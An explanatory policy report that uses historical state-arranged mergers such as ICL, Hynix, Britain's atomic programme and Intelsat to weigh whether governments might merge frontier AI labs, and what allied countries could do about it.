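Britain's Ministry of Technology opened in October 1964 with responsibility for the computer industry. The market was growing by more than 25 per cent a year, and ministers feared that imports would worsen the trade deficit and leave the country dependent on American companies, especially IBM. By late 1967, takeovers had left International Computers and Tabulators (ICT) and English Electric Computers as the main British computer companies.

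A merger had been suggested early on, but the two companies' machines could not run each other's programs. ICT sold the 1900 range. English Electric's System 4 followed a design by RCA and was compatible with IBM machines, according to the Centre for Computing History's *International Computers Ltd*. In 1967 experts from both companies concluded that they could design a new range able to take over work from either of the old ones, which cleared the way for a merger.

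Tony Benn, the minister of technology, presented the terms to Parliament in June 1968 (Hansard, 1968). The government would give International Computers Limited (ICL) up to £13.5 million for research and development over four years, provided ICL raised its own research spending. It would also pay £3.5 million for 10.5 per cent of the shares. Plessey, a maker of telephone equipment, would invest £18 million at three times the government's price per share. Plessey and English Electric would each own 18 per cent, and ICT's former shareholders would hold the rest, according to the Science Museum Group's *International Computers Limited*.

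Benn did not compel the companies to merge. He said they regarded the state's shareholding as essential, and he promised to stay out of daily management. The Conservative spokesman, David Price, supported the general idea but doubted that Britain was a large enough market for a company with such a wide range. About 1,400 computers were in use in Britain at the end of 1967, against 35,000 in the United States, so an American company could spread the cost of designing a new machine over many more customers. Price wanted ICL to find a European partner. Earlier in the debate, Benn had told another member that the British companies should merge first, because it would have been a great mistake to leave two small firms pursuing different technologies.

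ICL became the largest company outside the United States that specialised in commercial and scientific computers. Its new range, the 2900, did not appear until October 1974, and until then ICL had to support its old ranges. The government lent another £40 million in the early 1970s to keep development going, according to Grace's Guide, a reference work on British industry. ICL eventually spent about £500 million on the 2900, nearly 30 times what the government had promised in 1968.

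After a decade the merger looked like a success. Turnover rose from £150 million in 1972 to £624 million in 1979, and profit from £3 million to £45 million, according to figures in Hansard (1981). Inflation accounts for much of this growth, since British prices had risen by 1979 to about two and a half times their 1972 level. In 1976 the state moved its shares to the National Enterprise Board, a public investment body, which bought a further 13.9 per cent for nearly £7 million, as Hansard (1976) records. Margaret Thatcher's government sold the whole stake in 1979 at a profit of £24 million.

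Within 18 months ICL needed rescuing. A worldwide recession had cut demand for large computers, and a strong pound hurt ICL because it made half its sales abroad. In March 1981 the industry secretary, Sir Keith Joseph, announced that the government would guarantee up to £200 million of bank loans for two years. Joseph disliked state intervention and the government had sold its shares in ICL, but it could not let the company fail because some 20 departments used ICL machines, worth more than £300 million in all, for work such as defence, tax collection and social security (Hansard's *International Computers Ltd*).

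ICL's new managers cut many jobs and replaced the company's own chip development with technology from the Japanese company Fujitsu, according to BCS's *ICL a British flagship*. Standard Telephones and Cables (STC) bought ICL in 1984. In 1990 Fujitsu agreed to buy ICL for $1.2 billion, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Fujitsu in $1.2-Billion Buyout of British Firm* (1990), and took 80 per cent of the company. ICL was profitable, but The Christian Science Monitor's *Fujitsu Bids For British Firm* reported that STC lacked the cash to invest in it.

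Nearly thirty years after the merger, ICL still employed more than 19,000 people. Its 1997 revenue was almost £2.5 billion, but its pre-tax profit was only £30 million, according to ITWeb. Times Higher Education reported that it was turning into a reseller of systems built on Microsoft's software. Benn had wanted a British-owned rival to IBM, but ICL was British-owned for only 22 years and was never much of a rival even at its height. In 1981, IBM's turnover was 15 times as large.

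### Hynix: a merger enforced by the banks

South Korea's merger resulted from a debt crisis. After the won collapsed in late 1997, the government blamed much of the damage on the chaebol, family-controlled conglomerates that had borrowed heavily to build more factories than they could use. President Kim Dae-jung pressed the five largest to swap or combine businesses in a series of "Big Deals".

These deals were officially voluntary. Under the Financial Services Commission's *Agreement for the Restructuring of the Top 5 Chaebol* (1998), dated 7 December, Hyundai and LG would combine their memory-chip businesses, with one owning 70 per cent and the other 30. Consultants would help decide by 25 December which of them would be in charge. If the deal failed, the banks would stop lending to whichever company was responsible and call in its existing loans.

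The consultants, Arthur D. Little, chose Hyundai. LG rejected the choice, and the government threatened it with financial penalties, according to Computable's *LG Semicon spartelt tegen in fusieproces* (1998). The banks then suspended new loans to LG's chip company, LG Semicon, and discussed recalling existing ones. LG Semicon's president said the company would sue the consultants for a distorted assessment (Computable's *Banken weigeren kredietverlening aan tegenstribbelend LG Semicon* (1999)).

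LG gave way in January 1999 and agreed to sell its whole stake, leaving only the price to negotiate. The technology journalist Mike Newlands reported that LG wanted cash plus half of the gains expected from the merger, and that Hyundai had rashly estimated those gains at $6.2 billion. A credit freeze could force LG to sell because LG depended on bank loans. The leading AI labs rely far more on shareholders and on their parent companies' profits, so a government would need some other threat.

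Hyundai paid 2.56 trillion won, roughly $2.2 billion. In the 1999 announcement, SK hynix's *Hyundai Receives 91.22 Million LG Semicon Shares on July 7*, Hyundai promised to save about $6 billion over five years, partly by not building duplicate production lines, which cost $2.5 billion each. It also expected to launch new products six to 12 months sooner. Together the companies had 17 per cent of the market, just behind Samsung's 19 per cent.

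Robert Fallon, who later ran the company's main creditor, Korea Exchange Bank, thought Hyundai had paid far too much. At a seminar described in Columbia Business School's *Hynix Semiconductor* (2008), he said that Hyundai paid 6.1 trillion won for a business worth 1.3 trillion, and that the political pressure was too intense for it to object. The 6.1 trillion presumably includes LG Semicon's debts. He said the merged company owed almost $14 billion in 1999.

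Chip prices then fell by more than 80 per cent. In 2001 the company, newly renamed Hynix, had 6 trillion won of debt falling due and owed 2 trillion a year in interest, according to Leahy's *Korea*, an account of the rescue in the finance magazine Euromoney. IR Impact's *Rising from the ashes* (2001) reported that the government made the creditors reschedule the debt because Hynix could have brought down three of its banks.

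Three years after the government forced the merger, it and the banks tried to sell Hynix's memory business to Micron, an American competitor, for Micron shares first valued at $3.8 billion. Micron's share price then fell, Micron would not adjust the terms, and the Hynix board unanimously rejected the deal in 2002.

The creditors, more than 130 of them, took control. They cancelled $7 billion of debt, partly in exchange for shares, and sold nearly everything except the memory business. Hynix made a record profit of more than $2 billion in 2006. It then expanded just as chip prices fell again. In January 2009, almost ten years after LG gave in, the banks promised 800 billion won in new loans and capital.

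The creditors controlled Hynix until 2012, when SK Telecom, part of the SK conglomerate, bought about a fifth of it for some 3.4 trillion won. The next year SK Hynix introduced high-bandwidth memory, which stacks memory chips to feed data to a processor quickly. AI chips turned out to need a great deal of it. In early 2025 SK Hynix passed Samsung to become the largest maker of DRAM, the main type of computer memory, and its operating profit for the year was 47 trillion won (about $35 billion).

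### How much credit the Hynix merger deserves

The merger gave Hynix the capacity and engineers of two companies in an industry where each new factory cost billions. It is not obvious that either Hyundai's or LG's chip business would have survived the slump of 2001 alone. Hynix, now SK Hynix, is one of only three companies that still make DRAM on a very large scale outside China, along with Samsung and Micron.

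But the merger also created much of the debt that nearly destroyed the company. The people who ran the rescue attribute the recovery mostly to later events. Eui-Jei Woo, the chief executive from 2002 to 2007, said engineers produced new generations of chips on old equipment, spending 400 billion won where competitors spent 750 billion. A partnership with the European company STMicroelectronics gave Hynix access to a $2 billion factory in China for $250 million in cash and some used machinery. It also let Hynix avoid duties of up to 45 per cent that the United States and Europe had imposed on its Korean-made chips because they considered the rescue a subsidy. Woo and Fallon had reason to praise their own work, but the write-offs and the factory are documented.

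In Japan, NEC and Hitachi merged their DRAM businesses in 1999, the same year as Hyundai and LG, forming Elpida, which later absorbed Mitsubishi's DRAM business. Elpida went bankrupt in 2012 and Micron bought it, so combining rivals was not enough to ensure survival in memory chips. The Hyundai-LG merger probably helped create the large Korean company that SK bought, but it probably contributed very little to high-bandwidth memory, which came 14 years later under a new owner.

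South Korea might also have achieved the same scale without forcing the merger. If the government had left both companies alone, the weaker might have failed in 2001 and the stronger might have bought its factories cheaply.

### Rivals, products and the state's exit

The loss of competition did the most harm in radio, where RCA had no strong domestic rival and soon used its patents against customers and competitors. ICL still had to keep up with IBM, which competed with it even for British orders, and Hynix had to keep up with Samsung, its rival in South Korea. A single American AI project would have Chinese competitors but, like RCA, none at home.

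Integration was hardest for ICL because its customers had written their programs for particular machines, and it took six years to offer them a common successor to those machines. Memory chips follow shared standards, so a computer maker could replace one company's chips with another's, and Hyundai and LG could merge their research almost at once. Their workforces took longer to combine. Hynix still had one union from each company in 2007, though Woo said they cooperated well. AI labs would face some of the same difficulty as ICL, since their research teams depend on different software and, in Google's case, different chips.

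None of the three histories describes a damaging exodus of staff, but that is weak reassurance that an AI merger would avoid one. A radio operator in 1919 or a Korean chip engineer in 1999 had few other places to work, while a leading AI researcher who dislikes a merger can raise money for a new company within weeks.

The state found it difficult to withdraw in Britain and South Korea. In 2006, when Hynix's share price was high, Fallon wanted the banks to sell their remaining shares. The government-controlled banks insisted on a Korean buyer, but no Korean company would pay $5 billion for their third of the company. The next year the creditors chose a former industry ministry official as chief executive, against Woo's advice, and he led the expansion that ended in the second rescue.

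The US Navy had the opposite problem. It had put no money into RCA and had no charter to enforce, so its influence faded within about two years, well before it stopped needing RCA's cooperation. A small shareholding might not have helped. The British government's 10.5 per cent stake in ICL let it nominate one director, but it was tied to the company mainly because its own offices used ICL computers. A government that ran its tax system and armed forces on one AI lab's models would be tied to that lab in the same way, whether or not it owned shares.

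### The mergers that are missing

RCA, ICL and Hynix are well known partly because they lasted, and other mergers arranged by governments did worse or better. France formed a national computer company, CII, in 1966, and Honeywell-Bull absorbed it ten years later. Britain's Industrial Reorganisation Corporation, a public body that arranged mergers from 1966 to 1971, backed both the electrical group GEC, which stayed profitable for three decades, and the car maker British Leyland, which the government had to take over in 1975. The wider wave of British mergers directly reorganised half a million jobs, according to History of Government's *The Industrial Reorganisation Corporation and the 1968 reorganisation of British manufacturing* (2019). That figure measures how much the government attempted, not whether the companies did better as a result.

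There seems to be no systematic study of how state-arranged mergers turn out, and so no success rate to apply to AI. A fair study would have to follow every such merger in a given country and period, including the forgotten ones, and compare the merged companies with similar ones that the government left alone. Even that comparison could make mergers look worse than they are, because governments tend to step in when an industry is already in trouble. A merged company that later struggled, as ICL did, might have failed sooner without the merger.

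## What would happen to labs in allied countries

When Washington helped create RCA, it pushed a British owner out of American radio. A merger of the American AI labs would raise a different problem, because one of those labs does much of its work in London, and several smaller labs in allied countries depend on American chips and investors. The closest precedent is Britain's atomic bomb programme, which was ahead of the American one until the Manhattan Project overtook and then absorbed it.

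### Britain's bomb

In March 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, refugee physicists at the University of Birmingham, calculated that an atomic bomb might need as little as one kilogram of uranium-235. Other scientists had assumed it would take tons. A government committee concluded in July 1941 that a bomb was feasible, perhaps within two years, and Britain began a secret programme code-named Tube Alloys. That October President Roosevelt suggested that the two countries coordinate their work or even run it jointly. Churchill took two months to answer, and the programmes stayed separate, partly because British officials doubted American security.

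Britain's lead in atomic bomb research lasted about a year. In July 1942 Sir John Anderson, the minister responsible for the British project, Tube Alloys, warned Churchill that its early work was "a dwindling asset" and that Britain would soon have little to offer in a merger. Roosevelt's advisers had already decided that they could manage without British help, and by early 1943 the Americans had stopped sharing information. Tube Alloys estimated that building a bomb alone would take 20,000 workers and half a million tons of steel, and would probably take too long for the bomb to be used in the war in Europe, so Britain went back to the Americans to ask for terms.

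Roosevelt and Churchill signed the *Quebec Agreement* (1943) on 19 August. They agreed that neither country would use the atomic bomb against the other, and that each needed the other's consent to use it on anyone else or to share information about it with them. A committee of three Americans, two Britons and a Canadian would agree the programme of work and allocate scarce materials. The two countries would share scientific research fully, but information about large plants only under ad hoc arrangements that the committee approved. Churchill also let the American president decide what commercial benefits Britain would receive after the war.

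The exception for plants let General Groves withhold information. The British and Canadian laboratory in Montreal, for example, received data from American research reactors but nothing about the Hanford reactors or the chemistry of plutonium. Leading British scientists moved to American sites, and James Chadwick, who led them, gave up hope of a wartime British project. Britain still had a say over the bomb's use, and consented to it in July 1945.

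The promises did not last long after the war. Roosevelt had agreed with Churchill in 1944 that full collaboration would continue after Japan's defeat, and President Truman signed a memorandum in November 1945 that called for "full and effective cooperation". *Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations*, a State Department memorandum by Arneson, describes the dispute that followed. Clement Attlee, the new prime minister, argued that Britain was entitled to American help because it had given up its own work during the war. Truman answered that he had meant cooperation only in basic science, not in the design of atomic plants.

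The *Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, known as the McMahon Act after the senator who sponsored it, banned exchanges with other nations on industrial uses of atomic energy until Congress declared that effective international safeguards existed. Passing on restricted data could bring up to 20 years in prison if the aim was to give a foreign country an advantage, and life imprisonment or death if the aim was to injure the United States. Treaties approved by the Senate and later agreements approved by Congress would override the Act. The Quebec Agreement was neither, and it was so secret that the senators had not seen it. McMahon told Churchill in 1952 that there would have been no such Act if they had seen it, according to the encyclopedia article *United States Atomic Energy Act of 1946*.

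Britain still had uranium ore that the Americans wanted. Under a July 1946 arrangement, the two countries split new ore equally, so it piled up in Britain while the American programme ran short. According to Arneson, the United States obtained most of the ore after a new settlement in January 1948, and Britain got exchanges of information in nine areas, which the Americans interpreted more narrowly than Britain would have liked. The settlement also replaced the Quebec Agreement, so Britain lost its say over the bomb's use.

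A small group of ministers had decided in January 1947 that Britain would build its own bomb, and it tested one in October 1952. The test did not restore the partnership with the United States, which tested a hydrogen bomb a month later. Cooperation returned only after Britain tested its own thermonuclear design in November 1957. Congress amended the law on 2 July 1958, and the two governments signed the *Agreement for co-operation on the uses of atomic energy* (1958) the next day. Its preamble refers to the "substantial progress" both had made with atomic weapons, and Eisenhower (1958) repeated the phrase about Britain when considering the agreement for approval.

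Britain thus regained access to American designs after its own tests had shown that it could do without them. The Soviet launch of Sputnik, the first satellite, in October 1957 also helped by making the US government keener on its allies' help. A lab shut out of an American AI project might find this only partly encouraging, because twelve years passed between the McMahon Act and the new agreement. An AI lab could not be behind for nearly that long and remain competitive.

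### The labs and who controls them

Tube Alloys belonged to the British state, but private investors own today's allied labs, and many of those investors are American.

| Lab | Main offices | Owners | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | London and California | Alphabet, Google's American parent company | Google's own chips and data centres, many of them in the United States |
| Mistral AI | Paris | Founders, venture investors, and the Dutch company ASML | Nvidia chips, partly at a data centre near Paris |
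| Cohere | Toronto | Founders and investors, including Nvidia | Rented, partly from the American company CoreWeave |
| Safe Superintelligence | Palo Alto and Tel Aviv | Founders and investors, including Alphabet and Nvidia | Google's chips |

Only DeepMind is clearly at the frontier. Google bought it in 2014 and merged it with its own research group, Google Brain, in 2023. DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis still runs the combined lab from London. Safe Superintelligence is an American company that Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, started in 2024 with a second office in Israel. Its founders said its first product would be a safe superintelligence, so outsiders have little to judge it by.

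Mistral has the most European backing. ASML, which makes the most advanced chip-printing machines, supplied €1.3 billion of the €1.7 billion that Mistral raised in September 2025 and received about 11 per cent of the company. Newer labs include AMI Labs in Paris and Ineffable Intelligence in London. The former Meta scientist Yann LeCun founded AMI Labs, which raised about $1 billion in March 2026, and David Silver founded Ineffable Intelligence after leaving DeepMind. Europe Sun's *Europe pushes AI sovereignty as G7 hosts tech leaders* also names Germany's Black Forest Labs, Italy's Domyn, Japan's Sakana AI and Britain's Synthesia. Most of these build specialised products, such as image or video generators, rather than competing with the largest general models.

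### How quickly access changed in 2026

Until June 2026, companies and governments in allied countries could generally use the best American models soon after release. Anthropic had let 200 institutions in 15 countries use an earlier version of Mythos to look for weaknesses in their systems, including operators of hospitals, power supplies and water systems (Al Jazeera, *US export ban on Anthropic’s AI models further strains alliances*, 2026). The export order of 12 June made no exception for allies, and the two newest models were unavailable everywhere for 18 days (Rasser, *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, 2026).

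G7 leaders met in France three days after the order. Human Events' *Trump admin will not give G7 allies access* (2026), from a partisan American outlet, relayed a report that the allies would not get the models. But diplomats told Reuters that leaders were discussing access for "trusted partners", which might be countries or companies, and that these talks were mainly with Howard Lutnick, whose department had issued the order (The Jerusalem Post's *G7 leaders discuss plan to grant access to US AI models*). The European Union was also seeking access to Mythos to study its effects.

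Some allied governments responded by asking for a closer partnership with the United States. European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen said that the United States and the EU would have to be strong partners on AI, according to B.T.'s *G7-ledere lover tættere samarbejde om kunstig intelligens* (2026). Others wanted to depend less on Washington, and *Mythos Export Controls?* (Kim, 2026) describes calls for "sovereign technology". Key (2026) warned in *What Trump's Anthropic AI ban means for Britain* that if such orders became frequent, companies that build on American models would always be a step behind.

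In a second restriction, aimed at Britain itself, the White House asked American labs in late September to stop giving unreleased models to Britain's AI Security Institute, arguing that the developers were American and the United States should test their models first. Anthropic then limited the institute's access to Mythos 5.1, according to the Russian newspaper Kommersant. By 11 October the administration had reversed the decision, according to *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026), which cited the Telegraph. Britain was preparing to press for tougher AI security and international regulation, according to *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026). In November, Britain and Norway agreed to explore joint testing and secure computing for public services (Teige, 2026, *Norway and Britain's AI Pact*).

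Both restrictions ended within weeks, which is some evidence that Washington values its allies' goodwill. But officials imposed them without consulting Congress and lifted them at their own discretion. Allies that wanted a firmer guarantee had no treaty to rely on.

### Absorption

An American project could absorb DeepMind more easily than any other allied lab. Alphabet could, willingly or under pressure, contribute its data centres and the weights of Google's Gemini models, and invite some of the London staff to join. The US government would not need Britain's permission. If the project's models came under an order like the one in June, most of the London researchers would need a licence to keep their access to the models they were developing.

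Britain could try to use its National Security and Investment Act of 2021, which lets ministers block or undo deals that give someone control of a sensitive company or asset, including know-how. In 2022 they stopped the University of Manchester from licensing vision-sensing technology to a Chinese company. The Act does not apply to Google's earlier purchase of DeepMind, but ministers might review a new transfer of research from London to an American project. They would probably be too late to keep DeepMind's model weights in Britain, since Google can already store them wherever it likes.

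The staff give Britain more leverage. Researchers who refuse to move can join Ineffable Intelligence or start another company, and the British government could offer money and compute to those who stay. Few Tube Alloys scientists had reason to refuse, because they wanted to win the war and could not build a bomb anywhere else. An AI project that needed particular people who work in London would have to offer them good terms, and could also offer Britain something.

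Safe Superintelligence is even easier for Washington to reach, because it is an American company that uses Google's chips. Investment screening would do little to help Israel if no foreign buyer were involved. Like Britain, Israel could mainly hope that the researchers preferred to stay.

### Junior partnership

An American project might instead admit allied governments or labs as partners, as in the coalition of democracies that Aschenbrenner expects. Cohere or Mistral might contribute researchers and run some of the project's work, while their governments supplied sites and electricity for data centres. In exchange, the partners would receive models earlier than other countries and have some say over how the models were used. The project would probably ask them to stop training their own frontier models.

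Amodei and Hassabis proposed a looser arrangement at the G7 summit, a US-led coalition that would shape international rules for AI. Altman suggested an international forum for testing. Canada supported the coalition, but nobody made a binding commitment, according to *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition* (Constantin, 2026).

The partners would have the most leverage where they supply something the project would otherwise lack. Britain has skilled testers, whose work on Fable 5 in June went beyond what Amazon had found. But the US government could do its own testing with some delay, and the September request suggests that some officials thought it should. Chip-making countries have more to offer, because the project could not replace their equipment for years.

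Britain's past nuclear agreements with the United States suggest which terms matter. Under the Quebec Agreement, Britain shared in the science but not in the large plants. The AI equivalent would be access to the research but not to the weights or the methods for training at full scale. The 1958 agreement gave Britain much more, including one complete submarine reactor, but it barred each country from passing the other's secrets to a third without permission. If Britain joined an American AI project on those terms, it might not be free to share what it learned with Norway.

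A partner would also need Congress to back any agreement. A promise resting only on a president's word could end as the Quebec Agreement did, when a new president read it differently and lawmakers who had never heard of it passed a conflicting law.

### Losing chips and models

Washington could also leave allied labs out of the merger and deny them what they need to catch up. Losing access to American models would hurt most companies in allied countries, but it might help Mistral and Cohere win customers. Losing access to new chips would badly hurt both labs. Their existing chips would keep working, but each new generation of models has needed more chips.

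American export rules cover Nvidia's chips even when a Taiwanese factory makes them, because the factory uses American technology. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that let 18 close allies and partners buy advanced chips almost freely and limited sales to most other countries. France, Britain and Canada were among the 18, but Israel, Poland and Switzerland were not. The Trump administration withdrew the rule that May, but a later president could again favor some allies over others with a similar rule, without a vote in Congress.

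Some allies could retaliate by restricting exports needed to make AI chips. Only ASML makes the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced chips, and the Dutch government licenses their export. Japanese companies supply essential chemicals, and AI chips need the high-bandwidth memory that SK Hynix makes in South Korea. A halt to memory shipments would affect Nvidia within months, while a halt to new ASML machines would mostly limit future factories.

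Carrying out these threats would also hurt the countries making them. SK Hynix would lose its best customers, and ASML builds the light sources for its machines in California, so Washington could retaliate by stopping its production. The countries with the most leverage also do not have the leading allied labs. France could not withhold Dutch machines to protect Mistral, although ASML owns a stake in Mistral and so has an interest in what happens to it. Britain's experience with uranium is another warning, because Britain gave up most of its claim on the ore and got only limited information in return.

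Washington seems unlikely to cut allied countries off from American AI completely while it wants their help against China. In November 2026, the United States and several partners signed a declaration to protect AI technology and its supply chains from risks involving China. Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* counts nine partners, while EconoTimes' *United States Joins Eight Partners in AI Safeguard Accord* counts eight. The declaration set up five working groups and imposed no immediate trade restrictions. Allied companies that lost American AI could also turn to open Chinese models, which Washington would like even less than sharing American ones.

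### Independence with public money

A government that distrusts American promises can fund a domestic lab. In 2024 Canada promised Cohere up to C$240 million for compute. South Korea set up a contest to choose its champions. In August 2025 it picked five teams to build national models with public support, and it planned to eliminate all but two in stages. The losing companies can continue with their own money.

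Funding for labs in allied countries is small compared with American spending. Canada's promised funding would cover about four days of Anthropic's compute contract with SpaceX, and Mistral's 2025 funding round would cover less than two months. Government contracts may be worth as much to these labs as grants, because armed forces and tax offices that cannot risk losing access to their AI will pay for a weaker model. The British government bought ICL computers for such work long after ICL had fallen behind IBM.

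Investment laws help keep these labs under local ownership. Britain requires advance approval for a purchase of more than 25 per cent of an AI company covered by its law. France screens non-EU investors' takeovers of companies working on AI, and Canada can review foreign investments of any size on security grounds. None of these laws stops an American company from hiring a lab's staff. In March 2024 Microsoft hired most of the employees of Inflection, an American start-up, and licensed its models without buying the company. An American project with enough money could do the same with Mistral.

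Britain's atomic bomb is the best example of a country keeping up on its own, but a bomb has a fixed standard to meet. The one Britain tested in 1952 was dangerous even though the Americans had better ones. An independent AI lab has to keep improving, so its government would have to spend more each year without knowing whether a model somewhat behind the frontier would be enough to protect the country.

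### A project that the allies own together

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) proposes that democracies build AGI jointly, on the model of Intelsat, which set up the first global satellite communications network. The United States and its allies founded Intelsat in 1964. They owned shares in the network and voted in proportion to them. An American company, Comsat, managed the system and initially held 61 per cent of the shares.

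"Intelsat for AGI" proposes a project with nine founding members: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The first five already share intelligence, and the other four are essential to making chips. France and Israel are not founding members, but other countries, including China, could join later. Members would agree not to train a model with more than 10^27 computing operations without the project's approval. That limit is ten times the threshold at which President Biden's order required companies to notify the government. The French lab Mistral could keep working below the limit, but France would have to join or accept the limit to stay on good terms with the members.

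The project would contract its research to one or more companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, and pay for training runs perhaps three to ten times larger than they would otherwise attempt. Half the data centres would be in the United States and half in other founding countries. Leaders of every founding member could shut them down with kill switches. If the technology allowed it, the project would also encrypt and divide the model weights so that nobody could use them unless two-thirds of the founders agreed. These measures are meant to stop the United States from seizing the project once it succeeds.

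Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) describes a bargain in which the allies would have real influence over only a few decisions and the United States would make the rest. The United States would hold 52 per cent of the equity and the other founders 15 per cent between them. Countries that followed the rules would share 10 per cent, and later members, including companies, could buy the remaining 23. Most decisions would need a simple majority, but major ones, such as which lab to hire or whether to release a model's weights, would need two-thirds.

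The United States could have more voting power than this suggests, because companies would get no votes. If the project counted only voting shares and companies bought the whole 23 per cent, the United States would hold 52 of the remaining 77 shares, or 67.5 per cent, just enough to pass a major decision alone. The main proposal also requires two-thirds of the founding members to agree, but the draft treaty in its appendix omits this safeguard, so allies would have to insist on restoring it.

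Forethought expects the United States to join, partly because its partners would share the cost and supply talent, and the project could secure first claim on the best chips. The allies could also threaten to withhold chip equipment, close their markets to American AI or build a rival, "an Airbus for AGI". Forethought concedes that many such threats look unlikely today, but argues that countries would behave differently if they thought they were about to lose all their power. That is plausible, though the same fear could make an American president less willing to share control.

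Even if Washington agreed to the plan, a project with nine governments could be slow, and each government would be another target for spies. The project could also concentrate power and reduce innovation compared with well-regulated private labs. Forethought accepts these risks and still tentatively prefers an international project, mainly because it would be harder for one country's leader to misuse. The note describes itself as unfinished work on a line of research that its author does not plan to continue.

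Intelsat's history should make both the United States and its allies cautious. The United States lost its majority on Intelsat's board under the permanent agreements that took effect in 1973, which barred any member from casting more than 40 per cent of the votes. France and Germany were held back because they needed an American rocket to launch their communications satellite, Symphonie, and the United States would launch it only if they agreed not to compete with Intelsat. Europe later built its own rocket, Ariane.

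The proposal's most practical advice is for the other democracies to form a coalition before they negotiate with Washington. Nine governments negotiating separately would be easy to divide, since Britain mostly offers researchers and testers while the Netherlands controls machines that nobody else can make. The nine governments had not formed a coalition by December 2026.

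## What the cases share, and how likely a merger is

Governments have combined rival organisations in war and peace, by means ranging from an appeal to patriotism to an act of Congress. The table compares these cases with the Manhattan Project, which put many firms under one command without merging them, and with a Chinese chip merger that failed.

| Case | Trigger | Owners | State the main customer? | Means | Resistance | Outcome |
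|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RCA, 1919 | Fear of British control of radio | Private, partly British | No | Persuasion | Reluctant British parent | One company, soon a near-monopoly |
| Manhattan Project, 1942 | War | Private contractors | Yes | Contracts, priority orders | Little | One project; firms stayed separate |
| Tube Alloys, 1943 | Cost of building a bomb alone | British state | Yes | Agreement between leaders | Early British doubts | Absorbed; Britain shut out in 1946 |
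| ICL, 1968 | Fear of IBM | Private | No | Grants, share purchase | Little | Rescued in 1981, later sold to Fujitsu |
| Conrail, 1970s | Bankrupt railways | Private | No | Act of Congress | Creditors sued | One railway company |
| Hynix, 1999 | Debt crisis | Private | No | Freeze on bank loans | LG held out for weeks | Two rescues, then a market leader |
| Chinese rare earths, 2010s | Many small mines, hard to police | Largely private | No | Production quotas | Illegal mining | Six groups, later fewer |
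| CRRC, 2015 | Price war abroad | Chinese state | Yes | Owner's decision | None of note | World's largest train maker |
| Hygon and Sugon, 2025 | Plan to sell complete systems | Mixed | In part | Share swap | None; share prices moved | Abandoned |

In every merger that went through, officials believed that the separate organisations were failing at something the state cared about, and the owners had no good way to refuse. General Electric had lost its only buyer, LG depended on its banks, the railways were bankrupt, and the state owned the train makers. A war was not necessary, and in most cases the state was not the main customer.

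Neither condition clearly holds in the United States. American labs lead the world, and officials have worried more about what the labs release than about whether they can compete. Their owners can refuse a merger because investors are still eager to fund the labs. Chinese labs are short of chips but close to the frontier, so officials have only a modest reason to think separate labs are failing. Chinese owners would find it harder to refuse, since Beijing can restrict chip purchases, share listings and foreign travel.

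The method also varied with the number of firms. Persuasion, money and pressure from banks each brought together two organisations, but governments used legal compulsion to combine many owners, as with the railways and the rare-earth mines. The United States has five leading labs and China has at least seven, so a full merger in either country looks more like the railway merger than the one that formed ICL.

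### Do rising costs leave room for only one lab?

Some people support a single project because they think one is coming anyway, so it would be better to start early and design it well. Forethought agrees that an inevitable project should start early, but denies that one is inevitable. An appendix to its 2024 note discusses three reasons to expect a single project: rising training costs, a runaway leader, and national security.

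The cost argument is that training will become so expensive that only one developer can afford it. Forethought answers that the number of developers the market can support depends on the ratio of revenue to cost. If developing a frontier model costs 10 and the market yields 25, two developers that split the market would earn 12.5 each, which covers their costs. A third would cut each share to about 8.3, and all three would lose money. If the market yields only 15, one developer would make a profit of 5, but two would each take in 7.5 and lose 2.5.

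Higher costs therefore don't reduce the number of developers if revenue keeps pace. If the cost rose to 100 and the market to 250, there would still be room for two. The example ignores that competition may shrink the market by lowering prices. A single developer would also be cheaper for society even at a cost of 25, because society would pay for only one model. Forethought replies that markets often tolerate such duplication, that rivalry may produce enough new ideas to justify it, and that antitrust law discourages monopolies.

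OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was more than five times what it was a year earlier. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*, puts revenue for the quarter at $10 billion for OpenAI and $16.96 billion for Anthropic. Anthropic's revenue a year earlier was $1.4 billion, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic says revenue surged 1,100% ahead of IPO* (2026). The combined total is approximate because Anthropic counts sales through its cloud partners in full, while OpenAI counts only its share of some such sales.

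Both labs' costs exceeded their revenue. OpenAI spent about $21 billion to earn $10 billion, an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion. Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million, but a profit margin of 15 per cent on its own adjusted measure. Its growth was slowing, though, and it had swung back to a loss (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). These figures suggest that the market could roughly support one independent lab at its current spending, but not yet two.

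They don't suggest that a merged lab would make money. The labs spend much of their money running models for customers, and a merged lab serving all those customers would still have to pay for that. It would save only the duplicated research and training. Google, Meta and SpaceX can also pay for AI out of other businesses, so the United States can have more frontier labs than the AI market alone would support.

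The labs have also promised to spend far more than they earn. AP's *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026) reports that Anthropic has committed $895.4 billion to computing and infrastructure, $70 billion of it due within 12 months. The $70 billion alone is slightly more than a year's revenue at the third-quarter rate. If growth stopped, Anthropic would have to borrow, raise more from shareholders or renegotiate. OpenAI's forecasts have already proved unreliable. Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses*, reports that in October OpenAI gave investors an annual revenue forecast $20 billion lower than the one it had given a month earlier.

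So the economics point towards fewer labs, as Forethought expected, but would probably stop short of one.

### A runaway leader and national security

The second argument is that one lab will automate AI research first and then improve its models so fast that nobody can catch up. Power would end up in one project whether or not a government merged anything. Forethought takes this danger seriously and proposes three ways to prevent it:

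- Outsiders would oversee how the leader trained and used its models.
- The leader would have to sell cheap access to models nearly as good as its best.
- It would have to sell rivals the weights of any model trained with a tenth of the effective computing power of its best one.

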